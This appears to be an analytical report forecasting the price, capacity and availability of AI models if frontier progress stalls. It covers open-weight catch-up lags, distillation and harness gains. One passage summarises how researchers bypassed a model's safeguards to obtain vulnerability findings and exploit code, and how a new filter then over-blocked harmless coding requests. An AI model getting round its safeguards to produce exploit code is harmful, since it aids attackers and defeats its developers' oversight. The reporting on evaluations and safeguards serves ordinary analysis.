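When chips are scarce, the price of an AI service no longer follows the cost of providing it. Better algorithms might still cut the computing needed for each task by a factor of three each year, but sellers without enough chips to meet demand can charge whatever customers will pay. They would then use the savings to serve more people before lowering prices.

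Under a deliberate pause, prices would depend mainly on whether developers may still train small models. If they may, prices should behave much as they would after a technical ceiling. A ban on all training would leave only hardware and serving methods to reduce costs. Zhu's figure of a 7% annual price decline for an unchanged model probably understates how fast prices would fall in that case, because developers have tended to pass savings on through new models instead of cutting the price of old ones. With no new models to sell, they might compete by cutting prices.

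To see how much the rate of price decline matters, suppose the accounting firm pays $100 in model fees to sort out a badly kept set of books, then $20 for an accountant to spend 20 minutes checking the result. If the model fee falls by the same factor each year, the fee after two years is $100 divided by the square of that factor.

| Yearly fall in price | Fee after two years | Fee plus checking |
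|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | $1 | $21 |
| Fivefold | $4 | $24 |
| Threefold | $11 | $31 |
| 40%, as in Zhu's index | $36 | $56 |
| None | $100 | $120 |

The tenfold and threefold forecasts give fees that differ by a factor of 11, but the firm's total cost differs by only half. For work that people check, an analyst can tolerate a good deal of uncertainty about the price. That uncertainty matters much more for work that nobody checks, such as sorting millions of receipts, and it grows quickly with time. If the $100 fee fell tenfold each year, it would be a tenth of a cent after five years, but two years of good data cannot support such a forecast.

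### Whether there are enough chips

A low price does not give customers access if the developer lacks the capacity to serve them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's chips could produce. It based the estimate on Nvidia's two newest chip families, which made up about 40% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, and assumed that they all ran Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's index. A model first reads the whole request, at a speed that depends mainly on how fast the chips calculate. It then writes the answer token by token, at a speed limited by how fast memory can supply data to the chips. Epoch AI calculated how long each step would take and corrected the results against 111 measured runs.

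The chips' output depends heavily on the length of the request. They could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second with 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens of input. An accountant who asks a quick question about a tax rule therefore uses about a fortieth as much capacity as one who has the model read a client's records for a whole year and write an answer of the same length.

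To estimate demand, Epoch AI assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use it as heavily as engineers at Meta or Apple. That gave 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second, so there was enough capacity for short requests but perhaps not for long ones. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figures are rough because they combine large and small models and because price cuts caused some of the growth. Later measurements, reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in November, showed that capacity for long, multi-step work had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

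Those supply figures hold the model's size fixed, so they leave out the savings from better algorithms. If a task of fixed difficulty needs a third as much computing each year as the year before, 3.4-fold growth in hardware capacity allows about ten times as many tasks, which would roughly match the growth in demand. Demand would also probably grow more slowly in a stall, since some of the recent growth came from new models that could do new kinds of work. A shortage could therefore ease within a year or two of a technical ceiling. After a break in chip supply, better algorithms alone would allow only about threefold growth in the number of tasks, and the shortage would get worse unless demand slowed a great deal.

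Developers could also use their training chips to serve customers. If a developer used 60% of its chips for training and research, moving those chips to inference would multiply its capacity for customers by 2.5, but only once. Demand would absorb the gain in about five months if it grew tenfold a year, or in 16 months if it doubled each year. The effect on the world's total capacity would be smaller because, as Epoch AI has pointed out, the top developers don't use most of the world's AI computing. Developers would also have to keep some chips for post-training and for building the small models that bring prices down.

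Developers already face this trade-off. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and charge for it by use because it was worried about capacity. In July it decided to keep the model in its more expensive plans, at half the usual limits. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributed the change to competition, chiefly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and wondered whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to make room for this.

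As this case shows, a provider short of chips can limit usage while keeping its posted price the same. It can also raise the price or switch customers to a weaker model. An analyst who has already raised the price forecast to reflect a shortage should not also reduce the estimated number of users for lack of chips, because that would count the shortage twice.

### When a model is not for sale

Money and chips do not give customers access to a model if its developer will not serve them. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, only to selected companies. Leicht writes that nearly all were American, and that OpenAI then restricted a comparable model. A developer may restrict a model so that defenders can repair their systems before attackers get the same tool. It may also fear that rivals will distil the model. A stall could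 strengthen this second motive, because a developer that cannot release a better model has more to lose when others copy its current one.

Governments can also withdraw models. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both for every customer to comply, because it had no reliable way to check nationality. Its older models stayed available.

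Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to work by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could do the same. This is the company's account of its own product, and the government published no criteria for its decision. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

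On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, around 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained restricted to approved organisations. Anthropic had meanwhile added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also stopped harmless programming requests more often and sent them to an older model, so some users got less from the same model than before, even after access returned.

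The dispute left the government's powers unsettled. The order imposed a licence requirement under export rules, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raises the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a person abroad. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questioned how voluntary the government's review of new models could be after the order against Anthropic.

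A similar order during a stall would probably be more disruptive than the June withdrawal. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few firms could have come to depend on it. After two or three years without a better model, many would have built their products around the same one. If progress had stopped at a technical ceiling, however, several developers would probably sell equally good models. A firm could then switch if an order targeted one company, but this would not protect it from an order covering every American developer.

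Countries without a frontier developer are exposed to that wider risk. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. It compares frontier AI with satellite navigation, where Europe built Galileo at great expense because the United States could deny its allies GPS, despite a decades-old alliance. The paper considers training a frontier model unrealistic for most countries, and recommends negotiated guarantees of access along with the ability to run open-weight models at home. Leicht suggests a bargain in which a country offers American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. If a company broke the agreement, the country could cut off the power. The threat would be more credible in a stall caused by scarce chips, when a developer would struggle to replace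 the lost computing power.

Average downtime is a poor measure of the risk of losing permission to use a model. Suppose a French tax software company faces a 10% chance each year of losing its best model for 18 days, about as long as the June withdrawal. The expected loss is only 1.8 days a year, or 0.5% of the time, but customers could miss the filing deadline if the 18 days fall just before it. The company's exposure depends mostly on what substitute, if any, its software can use from the first day. If it can switch to an older model that makes more mistakes, accountants will spend longer checking returns. Without a substitute, they will have to prepare the returns themselves.

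## Estimating how soon others can download or build an equal model

The developer of a closed model can ration it, raise its price or lose permission to sell it. These risks shrink once somebody else offers an equal model, especially one that anyone can download. Analysts usually measure how far off that is by the lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. In 2026 most estimates fell between two and ten months. Open-weight developers would probably take longer than that to catch up if frontier models stopped improving, because the estimates describe a period when these developers could learn from a leader that was still advancing.

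### Why followers gain on a stalled leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple theory of how capability spreads. A model's performance p depends on the money i that its developer spends on computing for training:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better chips improve f_h, the function that converts dollars into computing operations, and better methods improve f_a, which converts operations into performance. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

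As costs fall, more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and a given budget buys better performance (the performance effect). While both effects operate, a small developer can reach last year's frontier, but the biggest spenders have used the same improvements to move further ahead.

A stall ends the performance effect at the top. Pilz and colleagues discuss this case as a performance ceiling and conclude that smaller developers would gradually reach the leaders' level. The theory also implies how long this would take. If the leader spent B times as much as the follower, and the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can afford that level after t years:

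t = ln(B) / ln(g)

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition every nine months, and that hardware performance per dollar doubled about every two years. Together, these rates make g, the factor by which the cost of matching a given model falls each year, about 3.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would then need 1.8 years to match the leader's model, and one with a hundredth would need 3.6 years.

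Real followers have been much faster. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1, an open-weight reasoning model, with about a tenth of the computing behind OpenAI's o1, although the o1 figure is speculative. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that R1 was 130 days behind the closed frontier when it came out. The simple version of the theory underestimates followers' speed because it assumes that developers have only the models they train themselves. They can also study a rival's model, train on its answers and hire the rival's engineers.

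Three MIT researchers, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argue that low-budget developers would converge on the leaders even without a stall. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a research brief, summarises their paper, *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*. They compared a model whose training budget starts at $1,000 and grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" model whose budget stays at $1,000. Their measure was loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In simplified form, loss depends on effective computing C as follows:

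loss = E + A × C^(−α)

E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. Each doubling of C removes the same fraction of the rest. The better-funded model's lead grows at first, but better chips and methods keep raising C for both models, so the removable part of each model's loss shrinks towards zero, and so does the gap between their losses.

The argument assumes that both developers train on the same kind of data and that no new training method reopens the gap between them. The researchers are also unsure that it holds when models learn from data made or chosen by AI, which may teach them more than human text can. A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in value, because a slightly better trading model can take most of the profit. Convergence is easier to defend in a stall, because the meek model can catch up with a leader that has stopped spending but can only approach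 one that continues.

### Measured lags and why they differ

Raschka measures how far an open-weight model is behind by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or better score to when the open model's weights became public. He uses an index from Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

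Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Twenty-nine days later, its score was the same but its lag had grown to 93 days. In a stall, the lag would also grow by a day every day until the next open-weight release, even though the gap in capability was no wider. Analysts should therefore track the gap in scores instead, since a growing lag would not show that followers were failing.

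Epoch AI reported in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capability index. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months and about 7 points. The increase may be noise. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 has a range of 148 to 159 on the index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 155 to 166, so even the ranking of these two models is not quite certain.

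Whether a test's questions are public makes a bigger difference. A 2026 comparison of 17 benchmarks measured how long open-weight models took to pass a given score after a closed model had done so. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train models on tasks that resemble public questions, which raises the models' scores more than their usefulness. Part of the lag on private benchmarks may come from the testing itself. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them imperfectly.

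The estimated lag also depends on the task tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives a lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly and six to seven months for cyber capability.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. They took 8.5 months for reasoning models. For agents, which carry out long tasks with tools, they took 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. There is good reason to distrust such results, because the researchers still preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their own daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their set of tests.

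All these figures compare released models. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private, which would make the lag behind their best internal models longer than these figures show.

### Turning a lag into a catch-up time

Catch-up time is the gap divided by the speed at which followers close it. In Raschka's figures, the closed leader, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 368 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a gap of 31 points. Ergo scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The closed frontier had therefore gained about 45 points in 177 days, or roughly one point every four days. If Moonshot AI improved at that pace and the frontier stood still, it would catch up in about 122 days.

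The lag is shorter, at 93 days, because the best closed models had recently started improving faster. They gained 31 points in those 93 days but only 14 in the previous 84. Using the lag as a forecast would assume that open-weight developers can improve as quickly as the leaders did in those 93 days.

| Pace of the open-weight developer | Moonshot AI, 31 points behind | Amazon, 45 points behind |
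|---|---|---|
| Same as the closed frontier over 177 days | 122 days | 177 days |
| Half that pace | 244 days | 354 days |
| A quarter of that pace | 488 days | 708 days |

If the stall starts on December 3, an open-weight model would match Fable 5.2 in early April or early August 2027, based on the first two rows. The gap would widen if a closed developer then released a model it had already trained. If that model scored 20 points higher than Fable 5.2, Moonshot AI would be 51 points behind and would need about 200 days to catch up, even at the faster pace.

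Epoch AI's index shows the same difference between lag and catch-up time. The closed frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that pace, an 8-point gap takes about seven months to close, but the reported lag was four months. One reason is that closed models' scores rise in jumps. The first closed model to match an open-weight one usually exceeds its score, so the lag looks shorter than it would on a smooth trend. The followers' own speed is a better guide to catch-up time than the leaders'. DeepSeek's R1 scored 142 in its May 2025 version, and Kimi K2.6 scored 152 the following April. At that rate of roughly 10 points a year, closing an 8-point gap would take about nine months.

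### Learning from a leader that has stopped

Open-weight developers may not keep up even their past pace, because some of their progress comes from the leaders. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this for two countries developing AI. The follower's speed is a + δG, where a is the speed of its own research, G is its distance behind the leader, and δ is the share of that distance it closes each month by learning from the leader. When the leader halts, G shrinks, and so does the help the follower gets. The catch-up time is

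T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here u is the ratio of what the follower learns from the leader to what it finds out for itself. Dividing the gap by the follower's starting speed, as in the 122-day estimate, gives too short a time. The correct time is longer by a factor of (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u. If half of Moonshot AI's progress comes from the leaders, the factor is 1.4 and the catch-up time is about 170 days. If four-fifths comes from them, the factor is 2 and the time is about 245 days.

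In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind the leader takes 12 months to catch up, and about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backwards to the four-fifths, so the example isn't evidence that the true share is that high.

Epoch AI considers three ways in which a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models, which is called distillation. It doubts that the first two favour poorer developers much, because rich developers have more computing power for experiments and can copy too. Distillation helps followers more. Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the computing power needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Collecting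 enough data is feasible. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion tokens, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling Claude.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, intensified the argument over distillation. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, who thought distillation alone could not explain the model's results. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited a very talented small team and its research on training, model design and data. However, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that K3 did much worse than frontier models in mathematics and in a British test of cyber capability, and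 suggests that this uneven profile could be a sign of distillation. That is weak evidence, since less training in those two fields would produce the same profile. Epoch AI also points out that strong reasoning usually requires a model to learn from its own trial and error, which copied answers cannot fully replace.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) found no statistical evidence that followers depend on the leaders. It compared developers' new models with their old ones and with the best rival model. Developers improved most where they were behind, but once the analysis accounted for a developer's own previous model, a stronger rival did not predict a stronger successor. Diminishing returns could explain this, because early gains in any skill are easier than later ones. If so, followers would lose little when the leader stopped. The study is observational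 and cannot identify the cause, so it makes it less likely that a large share of followers' progress depends on the leaders, but does not rule this out.

Followers would no longer have an improving leader to learn from, but two things would soften that loss. A developer 31 points behind the stalled model could still learn a lot from its answers, provided that the model's owner kept selling access. Methods also spread over time. According to an essay in Lawfare, Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In a stall, followers would have time to learn the leaders' remaining secrets while few new ones appeared.

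The frontier has come close to stalling once. Cloutier and colleagues found that it rose little between GPT-4, in March 2023, and o1, in September 2024, because OpenAI was concentrating on making GPT-4 cheaper and faster. DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, scored 94.1 on their set of tests for that period, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. It came out seven months after GPT-4o and 21 months after GPT-4. Open-weight developers are stronger now, so they would probably need less than 21 months to catch up, but the episode shows that a nearly level frontier is not enough by itself for others to catch up quickly.

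If a technical ceiling began in December 2026, an open-weight model would probably match Fable 5.2 on public tests in 4 to 8 months. The lag on private tests was nearly twice as long as on public ones, so 7 to 14 months is a safer estimate for office work that resembles no public test. A collapse of investment would lengthen both estimates, because followers would lose training budgets too. A break in chip supply would also lengthen them if it cut off the followers.

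A deliberate pause could stop followers as well as leaders. The gap between them would then last as long as everyone complied, but the time needed to close it would still shrink. In Gan's example, computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

### What it takes to run a downloaded model

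Being able to download a model can be of little use to a small user, as Kimi K3 shows. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. It uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, but all of them have to be in memory. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The weights alone would take up six chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each, which is among the largest amounts on any chip that Nvidia sells.

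Moonshot AI recommends clusters of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, to run K3 efficiently, but the model will work on fewer. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a set-up guide from a widely used open-source project, includes a configuration with two servers of Nvidia's older H200 chips. A bank or a university could afford that, but an accounting firm of eight people could not justify the expense. The local contractor who might install a small model on an office computer could not install K3.

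The firm would instead rent K3 from a company that runs it. Willison found seven such providers on the marketplace OpenRouter when the weights came out, most of them charging the same as Moonshot AI. The firm would still depend on an online service, but no single company could withdraw the model. This protection is limited, because under the licence a business that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot AI if its group revenue passes $20 million in 12 months.

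K3 was not especially cheap either. The Decoder reports an average cost of $0.94 per task, against $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8. K3 used many tokens per task. Analysts who assume that open-weight models cost a small fraction of what closed ones do may be thinking of older or smaller models.

Two models with similar average scores can still differ at a particular job. On Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card, K3 roughly matches Fable 5 on a spreadsheet test, at 34.8 to 34.7, but trails it on questions about office documents, at 63.3 to 69.9. The firm might therefore see no difference when reconciling accounts but a clear one when searching a client's contracts. Moonshot AI acknowledged a noticeable gap in user experience. Some comparisons also understate the closed model's ability, because Fable's safeguards sent some of the test tasks to a weaker model.

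Open-weight models can be strong while being much smaller than K3. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes one with 375 billion parameters, less than a seventh of K3's size. It beat both of the GPT-5.6 models it was compared with on a test of banking tasks, though it was weaker in some areas, mainly expert-level science. In a stall, developers would have a strong reason to make small, strong models like this, because they could no longer compete by offering more capable ones.

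### Models that fit on one graphics card

A model that runs on an ordinary office computer gives its user far more independence but is further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. Longterm Wiki's summary puts the lag at 6 to 12 months for a single card costing about $2,500.

Epoch AI's index supports a more recent estimate. In February 2026, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 144.9. The first closed model to pass that score was OpenAI's o3, which scored about 147 in April 2025, so the lag was roughly ten months. At four bits per parameter, the Qwen model needs about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. The estimate is rough because the model's score could plausibly lie anywhere from 141 to 151. The score is also for a version that Alibaba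 hosts, and compressing the model to fit on a consumer card might lower it.

If a ten-month lag held, a model equal to the December 2026 frontier would fit on one card by about October 2027. It would probably take longer, because a small model can store less knowledge. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test and 62% on hard science questions, compared with 97% and 72% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters still scored 84% in mathematics but only 34% in science. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities, and the 35-billion-parameter Qwen is 80 times smaller than K3.

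A forecast for consumer hardware should therefore name the task. Within a year or two of a stall, small models might equal today's frontier at narrow work such as sorting receipts, but they might never equal it at answering unfamiliar questions about foreign tax law without looking anything up. Many users wouldn't mind this gap. Pilz and colleagues point out that for some jobs, a better model adds nothing once performance is good enough, as when a model already sorts receipts correctly.

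### What could end open-weight releases

All these estimates assume that a developer that matches the frontier will then publish its model's weights, but developers have changed their minds about doing so. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was leaning towards closed releases and that Meta, once the best-known American advocate of open-weight models, planned to keep its next generation closed at first. By contrast, the Chinese company Baidu opened its models after R1's success.

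A stall might give developers who catch up a reason to stop publishing their models' weights. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, said in The Decoder that Chinese companies publish weights partly because hardly anyone would pay for a Chinese model below the frontier. If so, a developer that reaches the frontier loses that reason to publish, because people will pay for its model. Ball also suggested that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many customers. If that shortage eased, they would have another reason to sell access instead of publishing weights.

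The Chinese government could also stop releases, though its present policy favors them. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers mainly want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care and other sectors, which free models help to do. Ball thought the government did not see the most serious dangers. If he is right, a major incident involving an open-weight model could change the policy quickly.

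The US government cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but Ball expected it to discourage the use of Chinese models without banning them, for example by having the Federal Reserve warn banks about possible hidden flaws. OpenAI would profit from such a policy, so his forecast deserves some caution. A regulated American company might then have to rely on Ergo or another domestic model, and by Raschka's figures the company would start nearly three months further behind. IFP, a think tank, instead proposes slowing the followers themselves through tighter chip controls and government help against distillation.

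Money may be the hardest constraint if investment collapses. A developer that gives its weights away has to cover its training costs in other ways, such as hosting, consulting or government funding. K3's developer tries to do this through its licence terms for large hosts. Amazon is in a safer position because it can rent computers to customers who run Ergo.

Others can download an equal model if even one developer that has one publishes its weights. If five developers matched the frontier and each independently had a 30% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would publish would be 83%. But the decisions are not independent. If four of the five were Chinese and an order from Beijing stopped them all, the chance would fall to 30%. An analyst should therefore count the likely publishers and also the governments and funders behind them. If all releases ended, people could still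 run and retrain the weights already published, so the best model available to everyone would stay near the level of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

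## Estimating what existing models can still gain from better products

Anyone who has a model's weights can keep getting more out of them after training stops. The weights fix how the model responds to a given input, but a better product can change what the input contains, how long the model may work, which tools it can use and what happens after a mistake.

In the 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and three co-authors reviewed techniques such as giving a model a web browser, prompting it to reason in steps, and choosing the best of several answers. They compared the techniques by estimating how much more computing power training would need to produce the same improvement. For example, if a model with a browser does as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the computing power, the browser is worth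 a factor of five. Most of the techniques were worth more than a factor of five, and some more than 20. When a technique needed further training, that training usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

From GPT-2 to GPT-4, each generation of OpenAI's main models used roughly 100 times more computing than the one before. Three fivefold gains would be worth about one of those steps if they multiplied, but often they don't, because two techniques can correct the same mistakes. The paper's figures also rest on other researchers' published results, which probably favour techniques that worked.

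Since 2023, developers have built several of these techniques into the models. Reasoning models now work in steps without a special prompt, and some models write their own tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test on unfamiliar games in which GPT-6 Astra wrote a route planner for a maze, then added code for fighting guards and predicting patrols. An analyst who adds the 2023 gains to a December 2026 model will therefore count some of them twice.

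### Which gains a stall allows

| Source of gain | What changes | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Better harness | Tools, memory, instructions and checks | No |
| More inference per task | Length of reasoning, number of attempts | No |
| Connection to an organisation's data and tools | What the model can look up and act on | No |
| Post-training for a trade | The model itself | Yes |

If a stall means that model weights stay fixed, it rules out only one of the four gains, post-training. If it means that developers stop training more capable general models, all four can continue. Under the strictest definition, the best model's performance in the best setup anyone could build stays constant. None of the four would then raise the frontier, but most users could still get much better results by using the setup that experts already have.

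Holding a model's weights fixed is the most practical starting point, because an analyst can test the same model in two products. The analyst can then estimate gains from post-training separately, so they are easy to remove if the rules of a pause forbid post-training.

### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives unusually clear measurements of what a harness adds. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, runs some models in two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it saves. The other, adapted to the developer's own system, preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets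 long.

At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, for about $26,000, and 98.6% in the adapted one, for about $17,000. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% in the standard harness and 98.0% in the adapted one. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in the standard harness in November, and ARC Prize's *Results* reports a score of 100% in the adapted one. Adapting the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score at the highest setting by about 36 points, compared with a gain of about 8 points from switching to GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard harness.

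OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters so much. The official setup in July discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the setup dropped the oldest moves too. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

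However, ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, already used both settings. Much of the gain therefore reflects how poorly the standard harness suited these models, and users of OpenAI's own products already have it. Those who can still benefit are customers of software companies that connect to the model in an older way. An analyst should measure future gains against the products people use today, to avoid counting improvements they already have.

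A change of harness can also look like progress in the model. ARC Prize's results list 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, using the standard harness, and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, using the adapted harness. In the standard harness, GPT-6 scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* made the same point about the headline score when GPT-6 came out.

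Other developers' models can gain as well. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 99.95%, compared with an official score of 30.16%. Strands was testing its own product, and the comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same games. A robotics result suggests that the effect isn't limited to games. According to *Robotics Harness Optimization*, an earlier system in which a model controls a robot by writing code succeeded in 68% of attempts when it could correct its code along the way, and in 24% when it could not.

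### Spending more on each task

A model can also do more when it has more tokens to work with. Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, measured this in offensive cybersecurity using METR's time horizons. With 2 million tokens per attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, says that rerunning the failed tasks with 10 million tokens raised this to 10.5 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that horizons in this field have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the extra tokens lengthened the model's horizon by as much as about ten months of new models would.

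That probably overstates the effect of the tokens, because Lyptus reran only the failures. A model that passes a task half the time will pass some of the tasks it failed on a second try, even with the same budget, while its lucky passes still count. Suppose that each rerun had an independent chance of success, and that success fell with task length as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, from 80% at 26 minutes to 50% at 2 hours 17 minutes. A second try would then raise the horizon to about nine hours without any extra tokens per attempt. Models tend to fail the same task repeatedly, so the real effect of retrying must be smaller, but it could still be a sizeable part of the gain. Users can benefit from retrying too, if they can tell when an attempt has failed.

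UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, provides better evidence that tokens themselves matter. It found that higher token limits raised both success rates and estimated horizons. It allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, and thought performance there would probably keep improving beyond that limit. Recent models gained the most from larger token budgets, so today's models may have more unused potential than those of 2023.

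Each further gain from using more tokens costs more than the last. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of the institute's work, says that each doubling of tokens adds a similar number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, success rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, getting from 30% to 50% would take about 13 times as many tokens, or some 660 million. An average run at the 50-million limit cost about $10, so the larger run might cost $130. That is cheap for a job that would take an expert a week, but far too much for a small task like sorting a receipt.

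Refinement loops combine a harness with extra inference. The model proposes an answer, the harness tests it, and the model revises it, often many times. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats these loops as the main theme of that year's progress on the ARC puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) describes a loop built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro that raised the model's score on the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, from 31% to 54%, but also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to about $31.

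By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on that test, far above what the loop had achieved. Companies have good reason to hesitate to build an elaborate harness when the next model may make it unnecessary. If models stopped improving, that reason would disappear, and a harness that takes a year to build could pay for itself over many more years. Falling inference prices would also make it cheaper to run.

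Some of the extra work also needs doing only once. The earlier robot system called its model up to 66 times per attempt. *Robotics Harness Optimization* instead has a model improve the robot's code in advance, then freezes the code. The finished code succeeded in 70% of attempts without corrections from a model during the attempt. An accounting software company could do something similar by having an expensive model write and test rules for sorting payments, then running those rules on every client's accounts for almost nothing.

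### A firm's own files and a trade's own model

A model can't reason its way to a fact it has no access to. If a builder pays $4,000 to a tool supplier, for example, the model might assume the money went on materials for a job. The invoice shows that the builder bought a machine to use for years, which the tax rules may treat differently. Connecting the model to the invoices fixes the mistake without making the model more capable. Connections also let a model finish a job, such as by entering the payment in the accounts itself instead of telling an accountant how to do it.

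Public benchmarks are a poor guide to the size of this gain because they cannot include a firm's private files. The firm can measure it by giving the same model 200 old jobs, with and without access to the files, and counting how many results an accountant accepts each way. It should choose jobs whose finished answers aren't in the files.

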